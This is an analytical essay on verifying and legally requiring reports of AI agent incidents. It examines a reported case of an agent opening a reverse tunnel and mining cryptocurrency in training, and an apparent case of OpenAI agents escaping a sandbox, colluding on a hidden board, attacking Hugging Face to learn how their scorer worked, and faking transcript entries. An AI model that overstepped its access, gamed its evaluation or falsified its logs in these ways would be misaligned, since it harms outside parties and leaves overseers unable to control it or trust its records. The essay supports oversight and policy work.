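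The other objection to relying on journals is that they are slow. *Nature* received the R1 paper about three weeks after DeepSeek released the weights, and published it seven months later. ROME's weights appeared about twelve days after the paper. Models also go out of date quickly. The Maco-RL team started with Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, and had also trained a successor, Qwen3.8, by the time they published later that year. A review as slow as R1's would often end after users had moved on to another model, and a developer who had to wait for it might reasonably decide to write less.

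This is a good reason to publish the report quickly but a weaker reason to publish the weights quickly, though supporters of openness often defend the two together. A team can post its account of an incident at once and correct it later if it proves wrong. It can also hold back the weights for a few weeks while a small group of outsiders tests them, as the developer of GLM-5.3 did. R1's referees could not test the model before release, because people had already downloaded the weights.

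## The case that an uncorroborated report proves too little

Sceptics of the ROME report argue that, even if the researchers were honest, nobody can test a reported incident without knowing which model was running, on what task and with what permissions. *Let It Flow* leaves all of this out. A laboratory could run ROME for a month without seeing a tunnel and still not know whether something other than ROME had opened the one in the report.

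Axios, The Block and the OECD database rely on the same two paragraphs, so they can't fill these gaps. Nobody outside the team has published corroboration.

### Five explanations for the same alerts

The team's evidence about the cause is the irregular recurrence of the alerts, their match with episodes of tool use, and the model logs. The team concludes that the model it was training with RL produced the behaviour by itself. But the behaviour could also have come from a teacher model (a stronger model whose attempts the team collected as training examples), or from an agent following instructions that someone had hidden in a task or a software package. An intruder or an employee might also have used the machines to mine.

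| Explanation | When alerts should recur | How they should match the agent's episodes | What the model logs should contain | Record that would confirm or exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in RL training | During RL runs, at a rate that changes between checkpoints | Always during that model's attempts | Harmful commands that nothing in the model's input suggested | The checkpoint and complete input for each episode |
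| A teacher model | Whenever that teacher works on similar tasks, even with no RL under way | Always while the team is collecting examples | The same kind of commands, written by a different model | Routing records showing which model answered each request |
| An outside intruder | For as long as the intruder has access, including between runs | Some alerts outside any episode | No matching commands, unless the intruder also controls what the agent reads | Login records, and a list of what started each process |
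| Hidden instructions or an infected package | Whenever an agent meets the same file or package, whichever model is running | Shortly after the agent reads or installs it | Commands that follow the planted text, or just a routine installation | The sandbox's files, and a repeat run without the suspect item |
| An employee | When that person has access or is running jobs | Closely if the person works through the agent, otherwise loosely | No matching commands, or commands that follow an altered task | The change history for tasks and settings, access logs, and the owner of the mining account |

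The model logs are evidence against an intruder or employee having started a mining program directly on the servers, since that would leave no matching commands from the agent. They are much less useful for distinguishing the other three explanations, because the agent issues the commands in each of them. An intruder or employee who could edit the tasks could also have made the agent do the mining.

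The Alibaba team excludes one version of the hidden-instruction explanation by stating that no task prompt asked for tunnelling or mining. But an agent also reads files, tool descriptions and the output of its own commands. The team drew its tasks from sources that included more than 20,000 public code repositories and developer forums, so the agent encountered a great deal of text that nobody at Alibaba had written. The team knew of the danger, since its own red-teaming system plants malicious files and misleading tool descriptions, but it doesn't report searching the incident's episodes for anything similar.

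An infected package could have caused the incident without giving the agent any instructions. The agent would run an ordinary installation command, and the package would then start mining. The logs would show the agent taking a step that led to the suspicious traffic, which is all the paper reports, but the agent would never have chosen to mine.

Attacks of both kinds are common enough to take seriously. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from CNCERT, China's cybersecurity watchdog, that malicious add-ons for agents can trick users into running software that mines cryptocurrency. Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking Attacks Target Alibaba ECS Instances* describes malware that outsiders used to mine on Alibaba's cloud servers. In November 2025, weeks before the ROME paper appeared, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described attackers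 seizing AI computing clusters through a flaw in Ray, a program that spreads work across many machines. ROME's training software, Alibaba's *ROLL*, also uses Ray, according to its project page.

Nobody has linked any of these attacks to ROME's servers. They matter because intruders were already known to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. An agent that began mining unprompted would have been something new, so that explanation needs stronger evidence. The model logs may provide it, but only the team has seen them.

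The most revealing evidence might be who owned the outside machine and the mining account. A reverse tunnel needs an outside machine that will accept it, and a mining program needs an account to pay. If either belonged to a known criminal group or a member of staff, that would nearly settle that a person was responsible. An agent could have found both, perhaps by using a public tunnelling service and copying an account address from a sample configuration file, so their existence alone doesn't count against the paper's explanation. But the team had the external address and doesn't report finding out whose it was.

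### Whether the agent was ROME

The teacher-model explanation starts from where the passage about the incident appears, which is in the paper's section on data composition, before the one on the training pipeline. The passage opens with the words "When rolling out the instances for the trajectory". In the paper's terminology, an instance is a packaged task with its environment and tests. On a literal reading, the incident happened while the team was collecting attempts at tasks for later use in training.

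ROME was not the only model making those attempts. The authors write that they ran several agent frameworks "paired with different LLMs" to get a variety of behaviour. They trained ROME on about 300 billion tokens of examples from teacher models working in sandboxes. They name two of these teachers, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 16 times as many parameters as ROME.

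A commenter raised this problem on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, under the 2026 post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*. The commenter added that the team fed the resulting safety data into "subsequent post-training", which suggests that the incident happened before reinforcement learning began.

The rest of the passage points towards RL. The authors say they compared the alerts with "RL traces", attribute the behaviour to "iterative RL optimization", and complain that mining took computing power from training. "Rolling out" is also the usual RL term for having a model attempt tasks. The team may have put an early version of ROME through RL, seen the alerts, and then built safety data for the next round. In that case, the passage would be in the data section only because the team responded by creating new data.

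One step also fits both descriptions. To choose tasks for RL, the team had several other open models, along with a version of ROME that had not yet been through RL, attempt about 60,000 candidates to estimate their difficulty, then kept roughly 2,000. Other models were therefore running commands even in work that the authors describe as preparation for RL. The repeated references to RL make ROME somewhat more likely than a teacher, but the opening words of the same passage suggest the opposite.

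The team could probably settle quickly which model was involved. Its sandbox system includes a proxy that intercepts every request an agent sends to a model and forwards it to the right one. Each request contains the full history of the episode so far. If the team kept these requests and their destinations, it could look up the episodes in question and name the model without exposing anything sensitive about Alibaba's network. The team lists central logging among the system's features but doesn't say whether it covers the proxy. If the model was Claude, the requests also went to servers outside Alibaba, and another company may have had its own record.

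If a teacher model caused the behaviour, anyone who tests ROME's weights to check the report is testing the wrong model. The right one would be Qwen3-Coder-480B, which anyone can download, or an unspecified version of Claude. The claim that ROME's RL training produced the behaviour would also be wrong.

ROME could still have learned the behaviour, though, because it was trained to imitate its teachers. An attempt that opened a tunnel and still passed the task's tests might have ended up among its training examples. The team checked whether the agent's behaviour matched the purpose of the task, and experts inspected a sample of the attempts, so these filters may have removed it. A laboratory could still usefully test ROME for behaviour learned from a teacher, but that would not be an attempt to reproduce the incident.

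### What "instrumental side effects" could mean

One reading of the paper's phrase for the tunnel and the mining is that both were by-products of an agent trying many commands in a poorly controlled environment. RL could leave such behaviour in place even if the behaviour never helped, because ROME's reward depended only on passing the tests.

On the other reading, the agent wanted money or computing power as a means to some goal. This claim is more alarming and needs different evidence. That evidence could be written reasoning in which the agent connects mining to its task, or an experiment showing that it stopped mining when mining could no longer help. The paper includes neither. Some of the collected trajectories include the model's reasoning, so relevant evidence may exist.

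The LessWrong post adopted the second reading, stating that the model had concluded that money would help it complete its task. One critic replied that the causes of a model's behaviour are hard to diagnose, and that the authors neither justify nor clearly define the cause they give. Another participant argued that the mining would count as instrumental even if the agent had lost track of its task and invented a new goal. That is true by definition, but only if the agent had a goal.

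The team itself may have offered a more mundane explanation. In March 2026 an X account called FutureLab2025 posted that a model had been doing a security audit, looking into abnormal processor use on a server, when it "went off-script" and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The LessWrong thread treats this as Alibaba's response. The account's name resembles that of the Future Living Lab at Taotian, Alibaba's shopping business, which helped develop ROLL. He, Wang and Li (2026), writing on the team's blog, also link to ROME's weights under the name FutureLivingLab. These similarities don't prove who runs the account. If the team does run it, the developers were not completely silent after the press coverage began.

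The post would explain why an agent thought of mining, because the agent's task was about the kind of symptom that mining causes. But the post is hard to reconcile with the paper. According to the post, monitoring caught the event immediately and everything stayed inside an isolated sandbox with no outside effect. In the paper, the violations recurred over several runs, the agent connected to an external address, and the mining was real, not simulated. The post doesn't mention a tunnel. The two accounts may concern different events, or one of them may be wrong. The post refers only to "a model", so it doesn't settle whether a teacher was responsible either.

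### How far to trust the authors

The best reason to believe the authors is that admitting the incident could hurt them. They acknowledge that the mining exposed them to legal and reputational harm, and Chinese authorities have been cracking down on cryptocurrency mining since 2021. They also did not use the story to attract attention. The announcement of the paper on Alibaba's project page for ROLL, dated 1 January 2026, describes the software, the model and the new training method. The ROLL Team's list of publications describes ROME in much the same way, and neither mentions the incident. As one LessWrong participant pointed out, people who had invented the story for publicity would probably have publicized it more.

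This is good evidence that the authors were sincere, but they could still have misread the logs. The same participant couldn't imagine competent researchers overlooking a colleague's code or a hidden instruction. Another replied, "I absolutely can imagine that." The paper has dozens of authors, and most of them probably relied on whoever investigated the alerts.

An employee who had been mining on company GPUs would have had a strong motive to blame the model, especially given the legal risk. The company had a weaker incentive to do the same, because a cloud provider might find a misbehaving agent less embarrassing than a successful break-in. There is no evidence that any employee did this, but the paper doesn't identify who investigated or whether anyone outside the project checked the result, so a reader can't rule it out.

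People on LessWrong also cited a prediction market on Manifold, where users bet on whether the story was true. Reasons for a "no" included an outside hacker, an employee using the model to mine, and dishonest authors. But the market resolves to "yes" if nothing new emerges before 2028, so one critic opened a second market that resolves to "yes" only if significant evidence appears.

The price in either market is weak evidence of what happened. Suppose a trader thinks it equally likely that the agent did or did not act by itself, and sees a 20% chance that proof either way will become public in time. The first market resolves to "no" only if the story is false and the proof comes out, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The trader should therefore value "yes" at 90%. The second market resolves to "yes" only if the story is true and the proof comes out, so the same trader should value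 "yes" at 10%, entirely because the rules differ. Another commenter noticed that the first market had no separate answer for an agent that mined unprompted but for no instrumental reason, so it also combined the questions of who acted and why.

Someone at Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran the paper through it and reported that it classified most sections as human-written but the incident passage as AI-written. Some LessWrong users dismissed such detectors as unreliable, while another defended Pangram's as one of the best and said the passage had read like a chatbot's work even before the result was known. Even if the detector was right, that would not show that the incident was invented, because researchers often use language models to draft or polish accounts of real events. It would, however, be a reason not to put much weight on single words such as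 "instrumental", which a chatbot might have chosen without any author considering it carefully.

### Precautions that don't depend on the cause

Supporters of early publication can reply that a laboratory doesn't need to know who opened the tunnel before it blocks tunnels. This is right for a fairly short list of measures, which would help under all five explanations:

- Block outgoing connections by default, using equipment outside the training machines, and require a second person to approve any exception. This would stop an agent or intruder, and an employee couldn't quietly lift the block.
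- Keep GPUs out of reach of sandboxes that don't need them, and send an alarm to people outside the project whenever a GPU is busy without a scheduled job.
- Store logs on a separate system where nobody can alter them, including the name of the model, everything it read, and the processes that its commands started.
- When an alarm goes off, preserve the sandbox before the system destroys it.

The first two limit the damage, and the other two would let investigators tell the explanations apart next time.

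Other measures depend on the cause. Retraining, the only fix the ROME team describes, makes sense if the trained model misbehaved, and may help an agent resist hidden instructions. It wouldn't stop an intruder or a dishonest employee, or prevent a teacher model from doing the same thing the next time the team collected examples. Delaying the release of the weights is also hard to justify if the model wasn't involved. But if it was, releasing them without testing for this behaviour exposes everyone who downloads them to the risk.

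## The case for required reporting and outside inspection

Alibaba's team may have the records that would show what caused ROME's alerts, but it decides which outsiders see them. Supporters of required reporting want a law that makes developers report such incidents to an authority within days, in a fixed format, and then lets outside inspectors examine the evidence.

Required reporting and outside inspection are more urgent for open-weight models because outsiders have little time to ask questions before the weights are uploaded. If the ROME team had told an authority as soon as it traced the alerts to the agent, officials could have asked for a test of the finished model before its release. Readers of the paper could also ask for one, but the team had no obligation to respond.

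Required reports would also let an authority compare laboratories. Intermittent alerts look like a configuration error to a single team. If four laboratories reported mining traffic soon after installing the same software package, the authority would suspect the package. If the alerts instead appeared wherever laboratories used the same training method, the agents would be the more likely cause. Pre-prints can't support this comparison, because developers choose which incidents to include and how much detail to give.

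### Who wants it

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. In response, US Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent safety testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral. Other members of Congress have proposed legislation. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a federal bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. It reported in September that no federal law generally required developers to disclose such behaviour if it had not yet caused concrete harm.

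One of the main arguments comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that advises the United Nations. It found that the companies that build the most advanced models largely design the safety tests for them, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without rigorous independent assessment similar to that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of AI safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill. The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so this is a finding rather than a recommendation. But it also notes that researchers consistently want developers to assess a model's safety before publishing it.

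Aviation is a useful model for reporting as well as testing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It discusses both accidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. ROME's tunnel may have been a near miss, since the ROME paper reports no damage beyond the computing time the agent used up.

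Not every proposal modelled on these industries would cover such an event. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation, but would require reports only after a model is deployed. Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), goes much further, calling for developers to report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. Kara also wants rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to establish which agent did what. Both would help settle whether the agent in the ROME report was ROME or one of its teachers.

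### What a report would contain

The most detailed list of contents comes from a September 2026 proposal. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an AI agent should include. They were mainly concerned with attacks on agents, such as hidden instructions, but they say their description of the agent could also serve for incidents that the agent itself caused. They propose 17 fields in three groups:

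- On the agent and its trajectory, a report would include all messages between agent and user, all the reasoning the model wrote, the origin and version of outside data, everything the agent read or changed, the autonomy its designers allowed, and the autonomy it actually exercised.
- On its capabilities, it would include the trust boundaries between components, the tools available, the tools used (with the exact inputs and responses), actions on the operating system, the agent's identity and permissions, the chain of people or agents who delegated the task, and the authentication tokens involved.
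- On its components, it would include the planned arrangement of agents, the agents that actually took part, the protocols that coordinated them, and every message they exchanged.

The ROME team's account gives partial information for two of these fields, the tools used and the actions on the operating system. Three of the others (what the agent read, who delegated the task and which agents took part) would make it much easier to tell the possible causes apart.

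But Pustozerova and colleagues intended their list for deployed agents, and it has no field for the checkpoint, the training step, the reward the attempt earned or the share of attempts affected. A form for training incidents would need all four. The reward, for instance, would show whether training was reinforcing the behaviour.

Storing this much is also difficult. A training run produces hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the proposal does not specify how to record them efficiently or which fields should be compulsory. Some of the contents are dangerous. An authentication token, for example, can give anyone who reads the report access to the system it describes. The researchers also warn that someone could attack a company to force its secrets into a report. They therefore distinguish the evidence a developer must keep from the smaller part it should disclose.

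Existing law requires far less. A report under California's SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the statute's text as reproduced by CounselStack. IRMI, an insurance research publisher, lists the same four requirements for New York. The ROME team's two paragraphs would nearly meet this standard, and the most obvious omission is a date. Under such a law, officials would have learned little more from a report than they could already read on arXiv.

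### The law in December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most for a case like ROME. Three are written for AI, and China's apply to computer networks in general.

| Rules | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Events in training | Report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of the weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Can count, but certain safety tests are excluded | No, but the state publishes an anonymised summary each year from 2027 |
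| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | Can count if they meet the definition | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Can count under the code, which covers the model's whole lifecycle | No |
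| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025 | Organisations that run networks or provide services over them in China | Harm to networks, systems or data from any cause, if it reaches the second-lowest of four grades | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Count like any others | No general duty to publish |

California's definition is narrow because it depends mainly on severe harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside it, partly because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that rules for only the largest and most expensive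 models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he later signed, also has a size threshold.

Required inspection has fared worse than required reporting. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed SB 53's independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and excluded models below the compute threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped third-party audits too. Illinois kept them in a law signed in July 2026. From 2028, companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year must hire independent auditors every year and publish a redacted report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These auditors will check whether a company is complying with the Act rather than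 investigate a particular incident.

Supporters of transparency laws disagree about how much California can verify. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, describe SB 53 as letting companies design their own safeguards while public bodies check their claims. They also say California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues more bluntly that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

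A company that signs the European code has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duty in Article 55 of the AI Act is binding. Another duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. It has applied since August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that legislators have postponed the main requirements for such systems until December 2027 or later.

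The AI Act exempts open models from only some of its requirements. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence, with its weights and architecture, need not prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for authorities and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends once a model is classed as having systemic risk, so an open-weight model in that class has the same reporting duties as a closed one.

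### Which duties applied to ROME

The AI laws mainly use training compute to decide which models to cover. For a language model, a standard estimate is

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 consists of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out and apply the correction. ROME has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, so the active figure is 3 billion. Alibaba trained the underlying Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, and the ROME team then added about 800 billion more:

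- Base model: 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 operations.
- Further training: 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (0.8 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations.
- Total: about 6.6 × 10^23 operations.

The European threshold for presuming systemic risk is about 15 times higher than the estimate of ROME's training compute, and the California and New York threshold is about 150 times higher. The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would close either gap. Counting all 30 billion parameters would raise the total to 6.6 × 10^24 operations, still below the European threshold of 10^25. The estimate also omits reinforcement learning, which would have had to process roughly 520 trillion more tokens to bring ROME up to 10^25, or about 520 million tokens for each of a million attempts.

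ROME therefore falls outside the American laws on compute alone. Alibaba is large enough to meet their revenue tests, and it may have trained a bigger model that makes it a frontier developer, the term for a company above the compute threshold. But California requires reports only for incidents involving frontier models themselves, and encourages them for smaller models. Even if ROME had been above the threshold, the incident would probably not have required a report, since the paper describes no injury, catastrophic harm or deception. Neither law was in force when the team posted its paper. SB 53 took effect the next day, and New York's law is still not in force.

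The outcome would probably be the same if Claude issued the commands as a teacher model. Any duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic, which might not have known about the event, and the harm requirement would still have applied.

In Europe, ROME's developers could have had some of the lighter duties, such as summarising the training data. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. ROME's further training used about 2%. The team's ties to Alibaba might instead make ROME a continuation of Alibaba's own model, but the lighter duties would not include reporting incidents in either case. ROME's developers were exempt from incident reporting under European law because the model was small, and its open licence made no difference.

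China's rules are the only ones that might have required a report, because they have no compute threshold. Attempts to reach other machines on an internal network and an unauthorised outbound connection could both count as a cybersecurity incident, whether an agent or a person was responsible. Reporting is compulsory when the harm is large enough, such as when direct losses reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000). At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the agent would have had to waste about 350,000 GPU-hours to cause that loss, or 1,000 GPUs for two weeks. That seems unlikely, but the paper doesn't report how much GPU time was lost or whether any data left through the outbound connection. The incident may also have happened before the rules took effect in November 2025. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if the team did file a report.

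General business law adds little. Merken and Scarcella point out that the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that conceal known dangers or make inaccurate claims about safeguards. ROME's model card might be grounds for such a case, because it advertises red-teaming but omits the incident. But the commission would have to show that the card was deceptive, and the omission alone may not be enough.

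Based on the published facts, no AI law required anyone to report the incident, and China's network rules probably didn't either. Supporters of required reporting can fairly say that the law has missed the kind of case they worry about, since ROME reportedly opened a tunnel with less than 1% of the compute needed for California's law to apply.

### Small teams and foreign servers

Lowering the threshold enough to cover ROME would also cover many small companies and university groups. They would have to store logs, learn the definitions and perhaps pay lawyers, even if nothing went wrong. New York's law exempts academic research, according to MultiState, but such exemptions exclude from the rules teams that may run agents with weaker containment than a large company's.

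What the agent did might be a better trigger for required reporting. Verma's coding agent tried to make files impossible to change inside a sandbox with no network, and requiring a report on every command like that would overwhelm an authority with trivial reports. ROME's agent reached an address outside the company. The law could require a report whenever an agent makes unauthorised contact with an outside machine, and leave other incidents to a voluntary channel. Wei and Heim discuss both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. This rule would place very little burden on a small team in most years, though the team would still need logs good enough for it to recognise such contact.

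Reporting and inspection rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. California has no practical way to inspect servers in China. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. That could in principle include a foreign model that New Yorkers run, but if the developer refuses to hand over its logs, New York still won't have them after imposing a fine. The EU can require a foreign developer to appoint a representative in Europe, but it exempts open models without systemic risk.

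Inspection would therefore depend on the Chinese authorities, or on the kind of agreement to share findings that Casar's call for international cooperation implies. As a partial substitute, hosting sites could require developers to state on the model card at release whether any version had caused a safety incident in training. A site can't check the answer, but it can refuse to host a model without one. A false answer would also be easier to challenge later than no answer.

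### The incentive not to look

California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers the incident, so a developer that investigates less may have less to report. If the ROME team had stopped at its first guess, that this was an ordinary security problem, it would have had no agent incident to report under any AI law, and the public would not have learned what happened. A strict reporting duty could push other teams to stop investigating early.

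Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation rules as evidence that mandatory reporting can work without making people afraid to report. Those rules combine mandatory and voluntary reports with "just culture", under which people who report honest mistakes generally aren't punished. They also require identifying details to be removed. Kara recommends trying safe harbours for developers who report early. Protection from fines would help, but reporting would still be embarrassing, and a small team under pressure to release may prefer not to find out about safety problems.

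Requiring developers to preserve sandboxes and logs after a serious firewall alert would deal with the problem more directly. The evidence would still exist even if they decided not to investigate. An inspector could examine it months later, and deleting it would be a separate offence.

### Reports that testers never see

Secrecy makes developers more willing to report incidents, but it also keeps the reports from people who could test the model. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says New York's reports are exempt too. A laboratory deciding whether to install an open-weight agent could learn how many incidents were reported statewide but not which models were involved.

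Confidential reporting could leave the public worse off. A company that has already told the authorities may see less reason to mention the incident in its paper, and its lawyers may advise against it. If Alibaba had reported ROME's behaviour only to an authority, researchers could not have criticised its account and other laboratories could not have learned from it. Nobody knows how often this would happen, but closed reporting makes it easy for companies to look responsible to the authorities while telling users nothing.

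Splitting the report would avoid this problem. The authority would receive the logs and addresses, and anyone could read a short statement tied to the released weights. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly suggest different levels of detail for public release, reproduction and court cases. To protect privacy, they also recommend that standardised reports use categories instead of narrative, but broad categories would give a tester too little information about a single open-weight model. For ROME, the public statement would need to include the checkpoint's name, the number of attempts affected, the sandbox's network rules and whether the team had tested the released version for the same behaviour. This would fit in a paragraph on the model card without revealing a customer's data or a server's address.

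## What investigators with logs add to a company's own account

Checking a developer's statement against the records is one way for outsiders to judge whether the statement is enough, based on how much the account changes. Nobody has been able to do this for ROME, but it is possible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face because three organisations described it from different positions. Hugging Face was the victim, and the agents belonged to OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices to read the agents' transcripts.

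The agents ran on two closed models. Customers can use one, GPT-5.6 Sol, only through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI never intended to release the other, a research model. The incident is therefore not evidence about the risks of publishing weights, but it is the clearest example of how a company's account can be checked against outside evidence.

### How the account changed in six weeks

Hugging Face posted the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had logs of more than 17,000 events and had informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible.

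OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". The article describes an agent that pursued a cybersecurity benchmark so aggressively that it escaped its test environment. The benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

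Over the following weeks, Hugging Face published a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI found that the incident had affected more outside services than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). By then the reported number of agents, start date and apparent motive had all changed.

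In late July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* referred to two agents. The newspaper had probably confused agents with models, since OpenAI was running many agents on each of two models. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, on which they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular, and OpenAI's records were needed to establish how many there were.

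That timeline begins on 9 July, but OpenAI traced the behaviour back to 8 May. That day, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get internet access through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. This early phase resembles the incident in the ROME report more closely than the July attack does, because the agents were in training, had ordinary tasks and made unauthorised outside connections. The similarity makes ROME's account more plausible but cannot confirm it.

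The account of the motive changed too. Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was meant to steal the benchmark's solutions. Fortune (2026) reported the same motive and suggested that the models might not have considered this cheating. The agents' written reasoning suggested a different motive to Wijk and colleagues. Many agents had tasks that were impossible as set and had already worked out the required answers by another route. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained those answers and fail them for it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in.

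The difference affects what other laboratories should do. A developer who relied on the July accounts would guard the answer key, while one who read the transcripts would also remove the impossible tasks. The difference is also a reason to be cautious about motives in the ROME report, which calls its agent's behaviour "instrumental" without quoting any of the agent's reasoning. Hugging Face had thousands of logged actions and still seems to have misjudged why the agents attacked.

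The early statements were still worth publishing. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that later changes to such statements don't mean public reporting failed, as long as companies date their corrections and don't alter claims silently. Hugging Face's first notice gave the correct date and nature of the attack, and it let users replace their access tokens almost six weeks before anyone published a full explanation.

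### What METR could and could not check

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

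The later visits led the investigators to revise their report substantially. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. If the investigators had stopped after the first visit, METR would have published a weaker account based on OpenAI's initial selection.

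They also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An outside reader of the ROME paper can't make even a rough estimate like this, because the paper doesn't report how many episodes were examined or how they were found.

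The limits on the investigation were considerable:

- OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, so the events in May were out of scope, as was the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.
- The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
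- They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The account of what happened in May therefore still relies on OpenAI's own statements. According to The Decoder, shortly before the first visit METR had called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how the motives arose from training. The investigation did not cover how the motives arose.

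OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. The company allowed only thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim extracts of reasoning in the private version, and cut some details of how the research model was trained. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but an inspector with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

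Even the transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such false entry. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this method, but could not rule out subtler uses. There is no sign that ROME's agent did anything similar, but the ROME team blamed the agent based on model logs, so an investigator would also want network records that the agent couldn't alter.

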